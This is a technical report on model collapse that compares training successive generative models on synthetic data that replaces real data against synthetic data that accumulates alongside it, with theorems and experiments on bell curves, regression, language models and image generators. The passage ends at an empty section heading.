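# Model collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data versus replacing it

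## What model collapse is, and the case that recursive training causes it

A generative model is a program fitted to examples, such as sentences or photographs, so that it can produce new examples of the same kind. Much of the training text for large language models, the best-known kind, comes from the web. Earlier language models now produce a growing share of the web's text, so later models learn partly from their output. Model collapse is the deterioration that may follow. The question is whether later models' error on real data keeps growing or levels off.

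Researchers study model collapse with a simple loop. They first fit a model to real data, meaning data from the source they want the models to learn. They then sample new data from that model (synthetic data) and fit the next model on a training set that includes some of those samples. Each round of fitting and sampling is a generation. For each generation they measure the test error, which here means the model's average error on fresh real data minus the part that no model could remove. Statisticians call this excess risk.

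The outcome depends heavily on what happens to the old data when new data arrive. Under the replace workflow, each new model trains only on the latest model's output. Under accumulate, it trains on the original real data plus all the synthetic data made so far. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, call these two "discard" and "augment". Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added a third workflow, accumulate-subsample, for when computing power does not keep pace with the supply of data. It keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. If every generation contributes n examples, and generation 1 is the model fitted to real data alone, the workflows compare as follows.

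| Workflow | What generation G trains on (G ≥ 2) | Amount of data | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Output of model G − 1 only | n | 0 |
| Accumulate | The real batch and all G − 1 synthetic batches | Gn | 1/G |
| Accumulate-subsample | A random sample from that same pool | n | 1/G on average |

When synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, real data makes up one percent of the training set by generation 100, and its share keeps falling towards zero. This decline might suggest that accumulating data only delays the effects of replacing it.

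In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) took model collapse to mean, for their theorems, test error that grows without limit over successive generations. Some researchers, including Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, count any increase in error as collapse. From here on, this report uses the first meaning unless it gives another.

### The warning

*The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 preprint by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, introduced the term "model collapse." The group revised the paper for *Nature* the following year. One of them, the security researcher Ross Anderson, wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, "Within a few generations, text becomes garbage." He compared the coming surge in machine-written text to plastic in the oceans.

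*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the version published in *Nature*, describes a process with an early and a late stage. Early on, the models lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Later they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety. The paper attributes this to three kinds of error that compound from one generation to the next. The primary one is statistical error, which arises because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly, so some information can be lost at every resampling. The second comes from the limits of the model family, such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. The third comes from the learning procedure, such as biases in the optimisation method or a poor choice of objective. More powerful models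 do not reliably help, since extra flexibility can either offset the statistical noise or amplify it.

Statistical error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words in the real source, and each generation's training set holds 100,000 words. The word will appear 0.1 times on average, and about nine in ten training sets won't contain it. A model that copies the observed frequencies of such a set gives the word probability zero. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, no later generation can bring the word back. Over enough generations, every word but one disappears, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

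Common words last a long time, though, and rare ones disappear first, as in the early stage of model collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that a word that appears λ times in the original corpus is still present after k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). After ten generations, this lower bound is about 10% for a word that appeared once and more than 99.99% for a word that appeared a hundred times.

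### The language-model experiment

The group tested language models using OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Repeatedly training a language model from scratch is expensive, so they fine-tuned instead, which means training an already trained model further on the new text. They scored the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a passage. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely options.

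Fine-tuning OPT-125M on the real text lowered its perplexity on this task from 115 to 34. Shumailov and colleagues then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset the size of the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process up to a ninth generation trained on generated text. They did this in five separate runs.

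In one variant, the researchers kept no real data after the start and trained for five epochs (passes through the data) per generation. Later models did worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. In the other, they trained for ten epochs, included a random 10% of the original data points in every generation's training set, and reported "only minor degradation". Perplexity in their charts ranges from about 35 to 60 for the first variant and about 32 to 42 for the second.

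The generated text also changed. Given a passage about English parish churches, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits sorted by tail colour. When the group used the first model to score later models' output, they found more and more highly predictable text and a lengthening tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced. They suspected that repetitive phrasing might explain the decline, so they penalised repetition during generation, but perplexity doubled.

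This is real damage, but the experiments don't show error growing without limit, a claim that rests on the mathematics. The models trained purely on generated text remained far better at the task than the untuned OPT-125M. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read the preprint's chart of the first variant as a rise in error followed by a partial recovery, to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model. That is somewhat milder than a loss of 20 to 28 points from a base of 34. The experiment also ran for only nine generations, and it never fully removed real text, because every generation's model wrote continuations of blocks from the original dataset.

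### A bell curve under replace

The simplest case is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n real points from it. Estimate the mean by their average, and the variance by the sum of squared deviations from that average divided by n − 1, which makes the estimate correct on average. Draw n new points from the normal distribution with those fitted values, throw away the old points, and fit again. Suresh and colleagues write out one step of the loop exactly:

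μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + a normal random step with mean 0 and variance σₜ²/n

σ²ₜ₊₁ = σₜ² × χ²/(n − 1)

Here μₜ and σₜ² are the fitted mean and variance after t fits, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a positive random number whose average is n − 1.

Take the mean first. The multiplier in the second line averages exactly 1, so the expected fitted variance stays at σ² for ever, and each refit moves the mean by a random step of expected squared size σ²/n. The steps have no preferred direction, so their squares simply add up. After t fits,

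E[(μₜ − μ)²] = tσ²/n.

With n = 100, the expected squared error of the mean is 0.01σ² after the first fit, σ² after 100 fits and 10σ² after 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit. If the sample size varies between generations, the error becomes σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …), and Shumailov and colleagues concluded that the sample size would have to grow faster than linearly from one generation to the next to keep the total finite.

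The fitted variance shrinks towards zero, although its average never changes. Each fit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a long product of such factors tends towards zero. For example, multiplying by 1.1 and then by 0.9 gives 0.99. For n = 100, the median fitted variance is about 0.36σ² after 100 fits and 0.00004σ² after 1,000. When Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 chains at this sample size, the spread went to zero in every chain, while the means settled at different values.

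The average variance stays at σ², even though almost every chain has practically none left, because a few rare chains have a very large variance. These rare chains also make the expected error in the mean grow without limit. That average describes most chains poorly, because their random steps soon become too small to move the mean much, and it settles at a finite distance from the true value.

The *Nature* theorem covers both effects, and in any number of dimensions. It measures error by the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two bell curves is (μₜ − μ)² + (σₜ − σ)². Shumailov and colleagues proved that this expectation goes to infinity while the fitted variance goes to zero with probability 1. It is tempting to read the second fact as the cause of the first. But a vanishing spread can only do so much harm: in almost every chain the term (σₜ − σ)² approaches σ², and its average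 never exceeds 2σ². The drifting mean supplies all of the unbounded growth, as Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out. (They mark the spread term as going to zero, which is a slip, but it leaves their conclusion intact.)

Even the drift depends on dividing by n − 1 in the variance estimate. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable, divides by n. The expected variance then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n at every fit, so the mean's expected squared steps form a geometric series and its expected squared error levels off at σ². For n = 100, that is a hundred times the first model's error. The model still ends as a spike at a single wrong value, which makes it useless, but it has not collapsed by the strict definition.

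Linear growth in error also occurs beyond bell curves. Dey and Donoho note that an older result by Jordan Awan and Zhanrui Cai, on estimates made from synthetic data, can be extended to show that error under replace grows in proportion to the number of generations. The pace depends on n, the number of data points per generation. Suresh and colleagues found that the spread vanishes over roughly n generations, so a bell curve fitted to a million points per generation would last for roughly a million generations. They take this to mean that forgetting is slow, at least in simple models with near-optimal fitting.

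### What the proof assumes, and why the authors applied it to the web

Every step of the calculation above throws away the old points. Without that, the next fit would not start from the last fitted mean alone, and the random steps would not add up as they do. The assumption is explicit in the *Nature* paper's general set-up, where each generation's data can mix the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original real data, in proportions α, β and γ. For the mathematics the group set β and γ to zero. (The paper first gave the zeros as α and γ, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put right.)

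Gerstgrasser and colleagues observe a practical reason to study the loop this way: replacing the data keeps every training set the same size, which makes generations easy to compare. But it is an odd way to represent the web because, as Kazdan and colleagues emphasize, people do not delete the existing internet each time a company releases a model.

Shumailov and colleagues' diagram of the training loop shows new synthetic data joining the existing data rather than replacing it, and the caption presents this as what happens on the real internet. They worried that if models write most new text and nobody can identify that text at scale, a developer who scrapes the web will get a mostly synthetic training set, even if the original data is still there. Companies that collected their data before language models spread would have what the paper calls a "first mover advantage". The losses would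 also fall on rare events, which matter for understanding complex systems and are often relevant to marginalised groups. Shumailov and colleagues therefore asked for continued access to the original data and a continuing supply of text that language models did not write. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable when training uses synthetic data alone, and report that researchers generally consider it irreversible.

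In the 2023 preprint, Shumailov and colleagues also repeated the bell-curve experiment while keeping the old data in a growing pool. They fitted each model to a fixed-size sample from the pool in one version and to the whole pool in another, and judged the changes "inevitable, although attenuated". The attenuation was considerable. Over a thousand generations, with a true standard deviation of 1, the charted error in the fitted mean reached about 0.8 when new data replaced the old, 0.4 with the fixed-size sample and 0.1 with the whole pool. In the caption for the last case, they note that the variance in the estimates falls over time as the data grow.

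## Why test error stays bounded when data accumulate

Keeping the whole pool helped in that experiment because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before, so its random errors change the next model less. These shrinking changes could still add up to a large error. Whether they do is clearest in linear regression, because its fitted models have an exact formula.

### The regression chain

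Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, set up the chain that later work adopted. Each data point has d numerical inputs and one output. In the real data, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². A model estimates the d weights from n data points by least squares, which minimizes the total squared difference between predicted and observed outputs. To make synthetic data, the model takes a set of inputs, computes their weighted sum using its estimated weights, and adds new noise of the same variance. Only the outputs are synthetic, so no model has to learn what the inputs look like.

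Dohmatob and colleagues analysed this chain with each generation's data replacing the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the data accumulate instead, and simplified the algebra by reusing the same n sets of inputs in every generation. They also assumed that the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the test error is the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

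Let w* denote the true weights and wₖ the weights of the model in generation k. Model k − 1 produced the labels in batch k, so a fit to that batch alone gives wₖ₋₁ + eₖ, where eₖ is the error caused by noise in the batch. When each new batch replaces the earlier data, this fit is the new model, so each generation adds all of eₖ to the errors before it.

Under accumulate, model k trains on k batches with identical inputs, so its weights are the plain average of the k separate batch fits. The average of the first k − 1 fits is the previous model, wₖ₋₁. Adding the newest fit to that average gives

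wₖ = ((k − 1)wₖ₋₁ + wₖ₋₁ + eₖ)/k = wₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k.

The new labels agree with the previous model except for their noise, and the noise counts for only one part in k. Generation 1 trains on real data and has error e₁, so after G generations the total error is

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + e_G/G.

The noise in one batch is independent of the noise in the others, so the expected squares of these terms simply add up. Dividing an error by k divides its square by k². Each eₖ has the same expected squared size, σ²d/(n − d − 1), provided n is at least d + 2. The test errors are therefore

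replace: G × σ²d/(n − d − 1)

accumulate: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²) × σ²d/(n − d − 1).

The sum in the second line approaches π²/6, about 1.645, and never passes it.

### Old data matter, not just more data

Accumulate also gives later models larger training sets, which alone might explain the bounded test error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore examined a variant of replace that Dohmatob's group had pointed out to them. In this variant, generation k trains on kn points, as many as under accumulate, but model k − 1 generates all of them, so all k batches contain new noise. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, so the test error follows the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G, which has no upper limit. Under accumulate, only one batch in k contains new noise, so the divisor is k².

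For an example, take σ² = 1, d = 100 and n = 1,101, so that the first model's error is 0.1.

| Generation | Replace | Growing, purely synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.164 |

If the squares of the true weights sum to 1, a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 1. Under replace, the test error reaches that level by generation 10. With the growing synthetic set, it would take more than 12,000 generations, so the error diverges very slowly. But reaching generation 100 this way takes 5,049 synthetic batches, compared with 99 under accumulate.

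Dohmatob and colleagues had described this logarithmic growth in their paper. They said that it delays collapse but does not prevent it, and that training on data from the intermediate models could in principle avoid collapse.

### The same sum in other settings

Reusing the inputs simplifies the analysis but isn't necessary. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that with new inputs in every generation, the expected test error under accumulate stays bounded and the weights converge with probability 1. Its formula gives a limit of about 0.160 for the example above. Under replace, with at least three inputs, the error goes to infinity with probability 1, not only on average. Most of the bell-curve chains, by contrast, stopped drifting once their fitted variance had shrunk. In the regression chain, the noise variance stays at σ² by assumption, so the steps never get smaller.

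Estimating an average leads to the same sum. Kazdan and colleagues analysed the mean of a bell curve when data accumulate, and *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) later extended the result to almost any distribution and any batch size, provided that the sampling error has the same variance in every batch. After G generations, the variance of the estimate is exactly 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/G² times the variance of the first estimate.

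Amin and colleagues also note that an estimate based only on the first batch, which is all real, does better because its variance stays at the initial level. In these models, accumulating data limits the harm from synthetic data but has no benefit over ignoring it. If every new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however, the error falls towards zero even with equal weighting. It falls in proportion to 1/G if at least half of each batch is real, and more slowly if less is.

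Two other groups independently published related results in 2024. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, studied a simple model of next-token choice and proved a bound on its drift that does not depend on the number of generations. However, their proof assumes that each model trains on the original real data plus only the latest model's output. They tested pooling the output of all past models only in simulations, where the drift levelled off.

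In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) studied a model that picks from a finite list of outputs, adds what it picks to its training data, and retrains. They too found a variance bounded by a sum of inverse squares, but they assumed that outputs are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities and that the training errors average out to zero given the chain's history. They describe the second assumption as hard to verify.

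People often alter a model's output probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs likelier, and one above 1 evens out the probabilities. Marchi and colleagues proved that if the model fits its training data closely, any fixed temperature other than 1 eventually erases the information in the original data, even though those data stay in the training set. Low temperatures tend to leave only a few outputs, while high ones make the surviving outputs about equally likely.

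The regression formula helps to explain why bias is so much more harmful than noise. Random errors partly cancel, so their squares add up, and the sum of 1/k² is finite. If every synthetic batch carried the same extra error b, nothing would cancel, and by generation G the model would be off by b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G), which grows without limit.

### Dey and Donoho's extension

Least squares and averages have simple formulas, and some commentators doubted that the π²/6 bound would hold without them. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, has no such formula, and a computer has to search for the best fit. Dey and Donoho proved a large-sample version of the bound for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma. Their densities have the form

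p(y) = h(y) × exp(η·T(y) − A(η)),

where η holds the parameters, T(y) is a summary of the data point, h(y) does not depend on the parameters, and A(η) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof makes three main assumptions. First, the inputs come from the same known distribution in every generation, as in the regression chain. Second, the parameters η depend linearly on the inputs. Third, in large samples, the error of the estimate is close to an average of separate contributions, one from each data point. Maximum likelihood normally meets the third assumption, as do many other common methods, including the sample median.

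Dey and Donoho first treat every batch as real. All the data are then independent draws from one source, and by the central limit theorem the estimation errors, multiplied by √n, jointly follow a normal distribution across the generations. They then correct for the fact that the later batches are generated by models. Each model misses the true parameters by an amount of order 1/√n, so its output differs only slightly from real data. Using a method that the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced in 1960, they find that this difference shifts the centre of the new batch's summary in proportion to the previous model's error.

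This leaves a Gaussian process, here a sequence of normal random variables in which each depends on the earlier ones by fixed linear rules. The details of the original model no longer matter. Anyone can simulate the sequence to compare workflows, as Dey and Donoho did for fixed-size sampling. When all the accumulated data count equally, the steps are the same as in linear regression. The variance of the estimate is G times the first model's under replace and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/G² times under accumulate. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted and true distributions, which is the excess in the loss that language models train on, grows by the same factors.

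Statisticians often express such a comparison as efficiency, the fraction of the data that a better method would need for the same accuracy. When data accumulate, efficiency relative to the first model never falls below 6/π², or about 61%. If the first model had 1,000 real points, every later model is at least about as accurate as one fitted to 608 real points alone. When new data replace the old, efficiency in generation G is 1/G, so in the same example the model in generation 100 is only as accurate as one fitted to ten real points.

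Dey and Donoho note that many neural networks end in a layer of this kind, including language models, which use it to choose the next token. The theorem can apply to that layer if its input features stay fixed, but it does not cover retraining the whole network.

### When the number of generations grows too

The theorem fixes the number of generations, G, and then lets n go to infinity. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) object in *When Models Don't Collapse* that this leaves out the worrying case, where the real share of the data shrinks to almost nothing. With G fixed, that share stays at 1/G while the amount of real data grows without limit. The theorem doesn't show how large n must be for a given G, so it offers little reassurance about that case.

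They answered the objection for maximum likelihood under accumulate, with models that generate whole data points rather than only outputs. Suppose a model has d parameters, and choose an acceptable probability of failure, δ. If

n ≥ c(log G + 1)² log²(7dG/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the parameters of the model trained after G rounds are within C√(log(4d/δ)/n) of the true ones. The constants c and C depend on the family of distributions but not on G, so the error bound does not worsen as generations pass. The required batch size is polylogarithmic in G, meaning that it grows like a power of log G. Going from a thousand generations to a million raises it less than sixteenfold.

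The theorem requires conditions similar to those long used for maximum likelihood. Near the true parameters, the logarithm of the probability density must be smooth, with bounded second and third derivatives, and its gradient must rarely be very large. Every model in the family must allow the same outcomes, and the data must carry some information about every parameter.

Under these conditions, adding one batch to k − 1 others moves the fit by roughly 1/k of that batch's error, as in regression, and the main part of the variance again adds up to at most π²/6. The approximation also leaves a remainder that may not average to zero and can slowly build up over the generations. Larger batches keep this remainder small, so the batch size n must grow with the number of generations G. For a fixed batch size, the theorem gives no guarantee over endless generations, unlike the exact regression formula.

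### How accumulating data can still fail

Barzilai and Shamir also showed that the bound cannot hold for every model that looks well behaved. They constructed model families that are consistent, meaning that a model fitted to real data converges to the true distribution as n grows, but in which maximum likelihood still collapses when data accumulate. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance cannot exceed 1, so collapse here means a large error that persists however big the batches are, rather than one that grows without limit.

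In the simplest example, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model mixes four uniform distributions and has two parameters, α (between 0 and 1/4) and μ.

| Range of the uniform distribution | Its share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 1 − 2α | (1 − α)/2 |
| 2 to 3 | α/4 |
| μ to μ + f(α), a narrow spike between 2 and 3 | α/4 |

Setting α to 0 gives the real source exactly. The width of the spike, f(α), shrinks extremely fast as α rises.

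When this model is fitted to n real points, raising α squeezes the second component into a shorter range, which makes the points inside that range more probable. Maximum likelihood therefore raises α until 1 − 2α reaches the largest data point, which is typically about 1/n below 1, so α is about 1/(2n). The first model is very accurate, since its total variation distance from the truth is at most log(n)/n with probability at least 1 − 1/n. But it gives a probability of about 1/(4n) to values between 2 and 3, which never occur in the real data.

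When n synthetic points are added to the real ones, there is about a one-in-five chance, for large n, that at least one lands between 2 and 3. The next fit can then place the spike on that point and raise α, making the spike so narrow that the probability density at the point becomes enormous. The density at the other points falls little, because the first component still contributes at least 1/2 at each of them. The gain outweighs the loss, so the maximum likelihood estimate of α is far from 0. If α reached its maximum of 1/4, the model would put an eighth of its probability between 2 and 3 and give values between 1/2 and 1 only half their true density. This happens at the second model, when half the training data are still real.

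In that example, Barzilai and Shamir choose f to suit the batch size n, but their other construction uses the same family for every n. The real data again lie between 0 and 1, but small fitting errors let synthetic points spread into the next unit interval, and then the next, until a point lands far enough out for a spike to dominate the fit. The total variation distance then reaches at least 3/8. Larger batches delay this, but the family can be chosen so that the delay grows arbitrarily slowly with n, for instance like log log n. For batches of a million points, log log n is less than 3, although the bound multiplies it by a constant that depends on the chosen confidence level.

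Both constructions depend on a lack of smoothness, meaning that a tiny change in the parameters can transform the distribution. The argument for accumulating data requires that one new batch among k move the fit by only about 1/k, but here a single point can move it by a large amount, however much old data the pool contains. Barzilai and Shamir call the examples artificial and think a counterexample without such jumps is unlikely to exist, but they have not proved this. The four-part mixture also violates the condition that every model allow the same outcomes, since values between 2 and 3 are possible only when α is above 0.

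## Experiments that compare replacing, accumulating and fixed-size sampling

Neural networks meet few of the conditions in these theorems. Nobody has proved that one more batch of data changes a trained network only slightly, so experiments are needed to test whether accumulating data protects it from collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues were the first to compare replacing and accumulating data directly, using text, molecules and photographs of faces.

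### Language models trained on children's stories

The text experiments used TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. The models were small versions of GPT-2, with 9 million parameters, and Llama 2, with 12, 42 or 125 million. Each model trained from scratch, in most runs with a single pass through its training set, whereas Shumailov's group had fine-tuned a pretrained model. Each trained model then generated a synthetic dataset the same size as TinyStories. The next model trained either on that dataset alone or on that dataset plus all the earlier data, including TinyStories.

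The score is the cross-entropy loss on real stories held out from training. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so losses of 1.82 and 2.91 correspond to perplexities of about 6 and 18. Some of the loss comes from randomness in the text that no model could predict, so changes in the loss matter more than its absolute level. Dashes mark results that Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not report.

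| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, growing synthetic set | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| The same, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | – | 2.62 | – |
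| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | – | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | – | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

The loss rose in every chain when new data replaced the old data, and fell slightly in every chain when data accumulated. By generation 8 of replacing data, the largest model was generating sentences such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk."

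Sampling at a low temperature made results far worse when data was replaced, with a perplexity of about 19,000 by generation 10. It made almost no difference when data accumulated, even though Marchi's group proved that a fixed temperature other than 1 can eventually erase the original information. Generation 4 is probably too early for that effect to show, because a quarter of the training data is still real.

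The growing, purely synthetic set again controls for the quantity of data. In both chains where Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried it, it closed about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating, so most of the benefit of accumulating came from keeping the older data. A synthetic set that grows faster might do better. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives how fast such a set must grow to prevent collapse in a broad class of simpler models.

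Under accumulate, later models took more training steps because they had more data, so the falling loss doesn't show that synthetic stories are good training material. In the runs with a fifth of the stories, one pass through the real stories and three synthetic batches gave a loss of 2.28, while three passes through the real stories alone gave 1.99.

TinyStories is also an easy test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it, so even the "real" data came from language models, and such simple stories contain few rare cases for later models to lose. Ten generations are too few to show whether error grows without limit or levels off at a high value. In the full-size GPT-2 chain under replacement, the loss rose by 0.57 over the first three synthetic generations and by 0.52 over the next six.

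### Molecules and faces

The second experiment used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules by refining random noise step by step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained it on 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. When data was replaced, the loss jumped at the first synthetic generation and then barely changed. Replacing the data did harm, but the loss did not grow steadily as the theory predicts.

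The results for faces fit the theory less well. The models were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress each image into a short code and rebuild the image from it, and can then generate new images from random codes. Each model trained for 100 passes on faces from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and generated 163,000 new ones. Under replace, the models ended up producing essentially a single face. Under accumulate, the test error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

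The last model trained on accumulated data could still reconstruct the glasses and hats in real photographs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that the codes for these details had shrunk to a small region of the code space, so random sampling seldom picked them. The slow rise in error resembles what the regression formula predicts for a systematic error, such as every model blurring its images in the same way, but the experiment did not test whether such an error caused the rise.

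They also cite contrary evidence from Martínez and colleagues, who in 2023 saw fast deterioration despite accumulation, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset. The decline seemed to occur only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already held, so that the newest batch always made up two-thirds of the training set instead of a shrinking share.

Random error alone would not explain this. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that when bell curves are fitted to accumulating data, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its first value, whatever the batch sizes. With batches twice the size of the pool, it stays below 4/3 of the first value, because large batches contain little noise. A systematic error would be much more damaging, because two-thirds of it would enter the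 model at every generation, making it grow in proportion to the number of generations.

Alemohammad's group had earlier trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on faces, and one arm of that experiment also accumulated data. The group concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same error curve as levelling off at a fairly low value.

### Bell curves, density estimates and larger language models

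Kazdan and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with Gerstgrasser's, then tested accumulation in three settings that Shumailov's group had used to demonstrate collapse.

The first was the bell curve. They ran chains of 100 generations with between 10 and 1,000 points per batch, and repeated each chain 100 times. Under replace, the fitted mean drifted and the variance shrank. Under accumulate, both soon levelled off. For one dimension they also proved where, in expectation:

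variance → σ² × sin(x)/x

squared error of the mean → σ² × (1 − sin(x)/x), where x = π/√n.

The proof uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance. Fit k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²), and a formula of Euler's gives the infinite product of these factors. For n = 100, the mean's error approaches 0.0164σ², compared with 0.01σ² for the first model. The ratio is 1.637, just under π²/6, because the small loss of variance makes later batches slightly less noisy.

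The two limits add up to σ², so the error in the mean equals the drop in variance. When data is replaced, the same estimate gives the same total, but the variance falls to zero. When data accumulates and n = 100, the variance falls by less than 2%.

The second setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps into a smooth distribution. To sample from it, one picks a data point at random and adds noise as wide as the bump, so every generation blurs the data a little more. Kazdan and colleagues used four standard two- and three-dimensional test shapes: blobs, circles, moons and a "Swiss roll". Over 100 generations, the loss on real data rose quickly when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, and stayed fairly stable when it was added to the earlier data.

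With a fixed bandwidth, however, they proved that the loss eventually diverges under both workflows. If the bumps have variance h², replace adds h² to the variance of the distribution each generation, or 100h² after 100 generations. Under accumulate, generation k adds only h²/k, because a new point often descends from an old, less blurred one. The total is about 5.2h² after 100 generations but grows without limit, so accumulation slows this systematic error without stopping it.

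In practice, people choose narrower bumps when they have more data. Kazdan and colleagues proved that the variance stays finite when data accumulates if the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), where n is the number of points. In some runs, accumulating synthetic data gave a lower loss than using the real data alone. They explain that synthetic points can fill gaps between the real ones, and that extra blur helps when the initial bandwidth is too small.

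In the third setting, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia. Under replace, each generation trained on about 12,500 synthetic examples. Under accumulate, the training set grew by that number each generation. At all three sizes, the loss on real data rose over ten generations under replace but not under accumulate. The largest model has more than 200 times as many parameters as any in the TinyStories chains, although fine-tuning changes a model less than training it from scratch does.

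Dey and Donoho ran tests closer to their own theorem. They fitted chains of logistic regressions to four tables of real data, including medical records and the Titanic passenger list, and to fixed features that pretrained image networks extracted from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Accumulating data again outperformed replacing it.

### Training on a fixed-size sample

The accumulate workflow requires more computing power with each generation, since generation 100 trains on 100 times as much data as generation 1. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested accumulate-subsample in the same three settings, as well as in linear regression and TinyStories pretraining. In all five, its loss on real data was between the losses for replace and accumulate.

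It is less clear whether that loss stops rising. Their abstract describes "slow and gradual" degradation, but in the main text the loss typically plateaus, at a higher level than when data accumulates. Dey and Donoho simulated their limiting process a million times over 100 generations, using the sample median to estimate the mean of a normal distribution. The variance seemed to settle above π²/6 times its first value, but they could not tell whether it had converged or was still growing slowly.

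For an average, a short calculation gives the answer. Take the first model's expected squared error as the unit, and suppose that n is large. Under accumulate, generation k adds 1/k² to the error of the pool's average. With fixed-size sampling, the newest batch also carries the sampling error of the model that produced it, since that model saw only n of the (k − 1)n points then in the pool. This sampling error has variance 1 − 1/(k − 1), so generation k adds

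(2 − 1/(k − 1))/k².

These terms still have a finite sum. The error of the pool's average approaches π²/2 − 3, or about 1.93, and drawing the final sample of n points adds 1. The model's error therefore levels off at about 2.93 times the first model's, compared with 1.645 times when models train on the whole pool. The same ratio applies to the sample median in large samples, so the curve that Dey and Donoho simulated converges. If the first model had 1,000 real points, later models would be about as accurate as one fitted to 341 real points.

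That plateau depends on the errors being purely random. When a kernel density estimate is fitted to a fixed number of points, its kernels don't get narrower, so its smoothing error keeps accumulating. Some models can therefore degrade slowly while others plateau.

Image generators have done less well with fixed-size samples. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10, on faces and on handwritten digits. They scored the models by FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. In one accumulate-subsample chain, the FID had reached 75.7 by generation 8.

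They found that when synthetic data replaced the earlier training data, the models gradually stopped producing new images and began to copy their training images. The generated images had gathered into tight clusters, which are easier to memorise. Shi and colleagues report the same shift when data accumulate.

They then replaced random sampling with a rule that repeatedly picks the image least similar to those already chosen. This cut the FID from 75.7 to 44.7. The rule does not use information about which images are real, but it tends to select real ones because they lie outside the clusters. For the face data, real images made up 65% of the selected set at generation 8, compared with 12.5% under random sampling.

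### Damage from guidance and inherited weights

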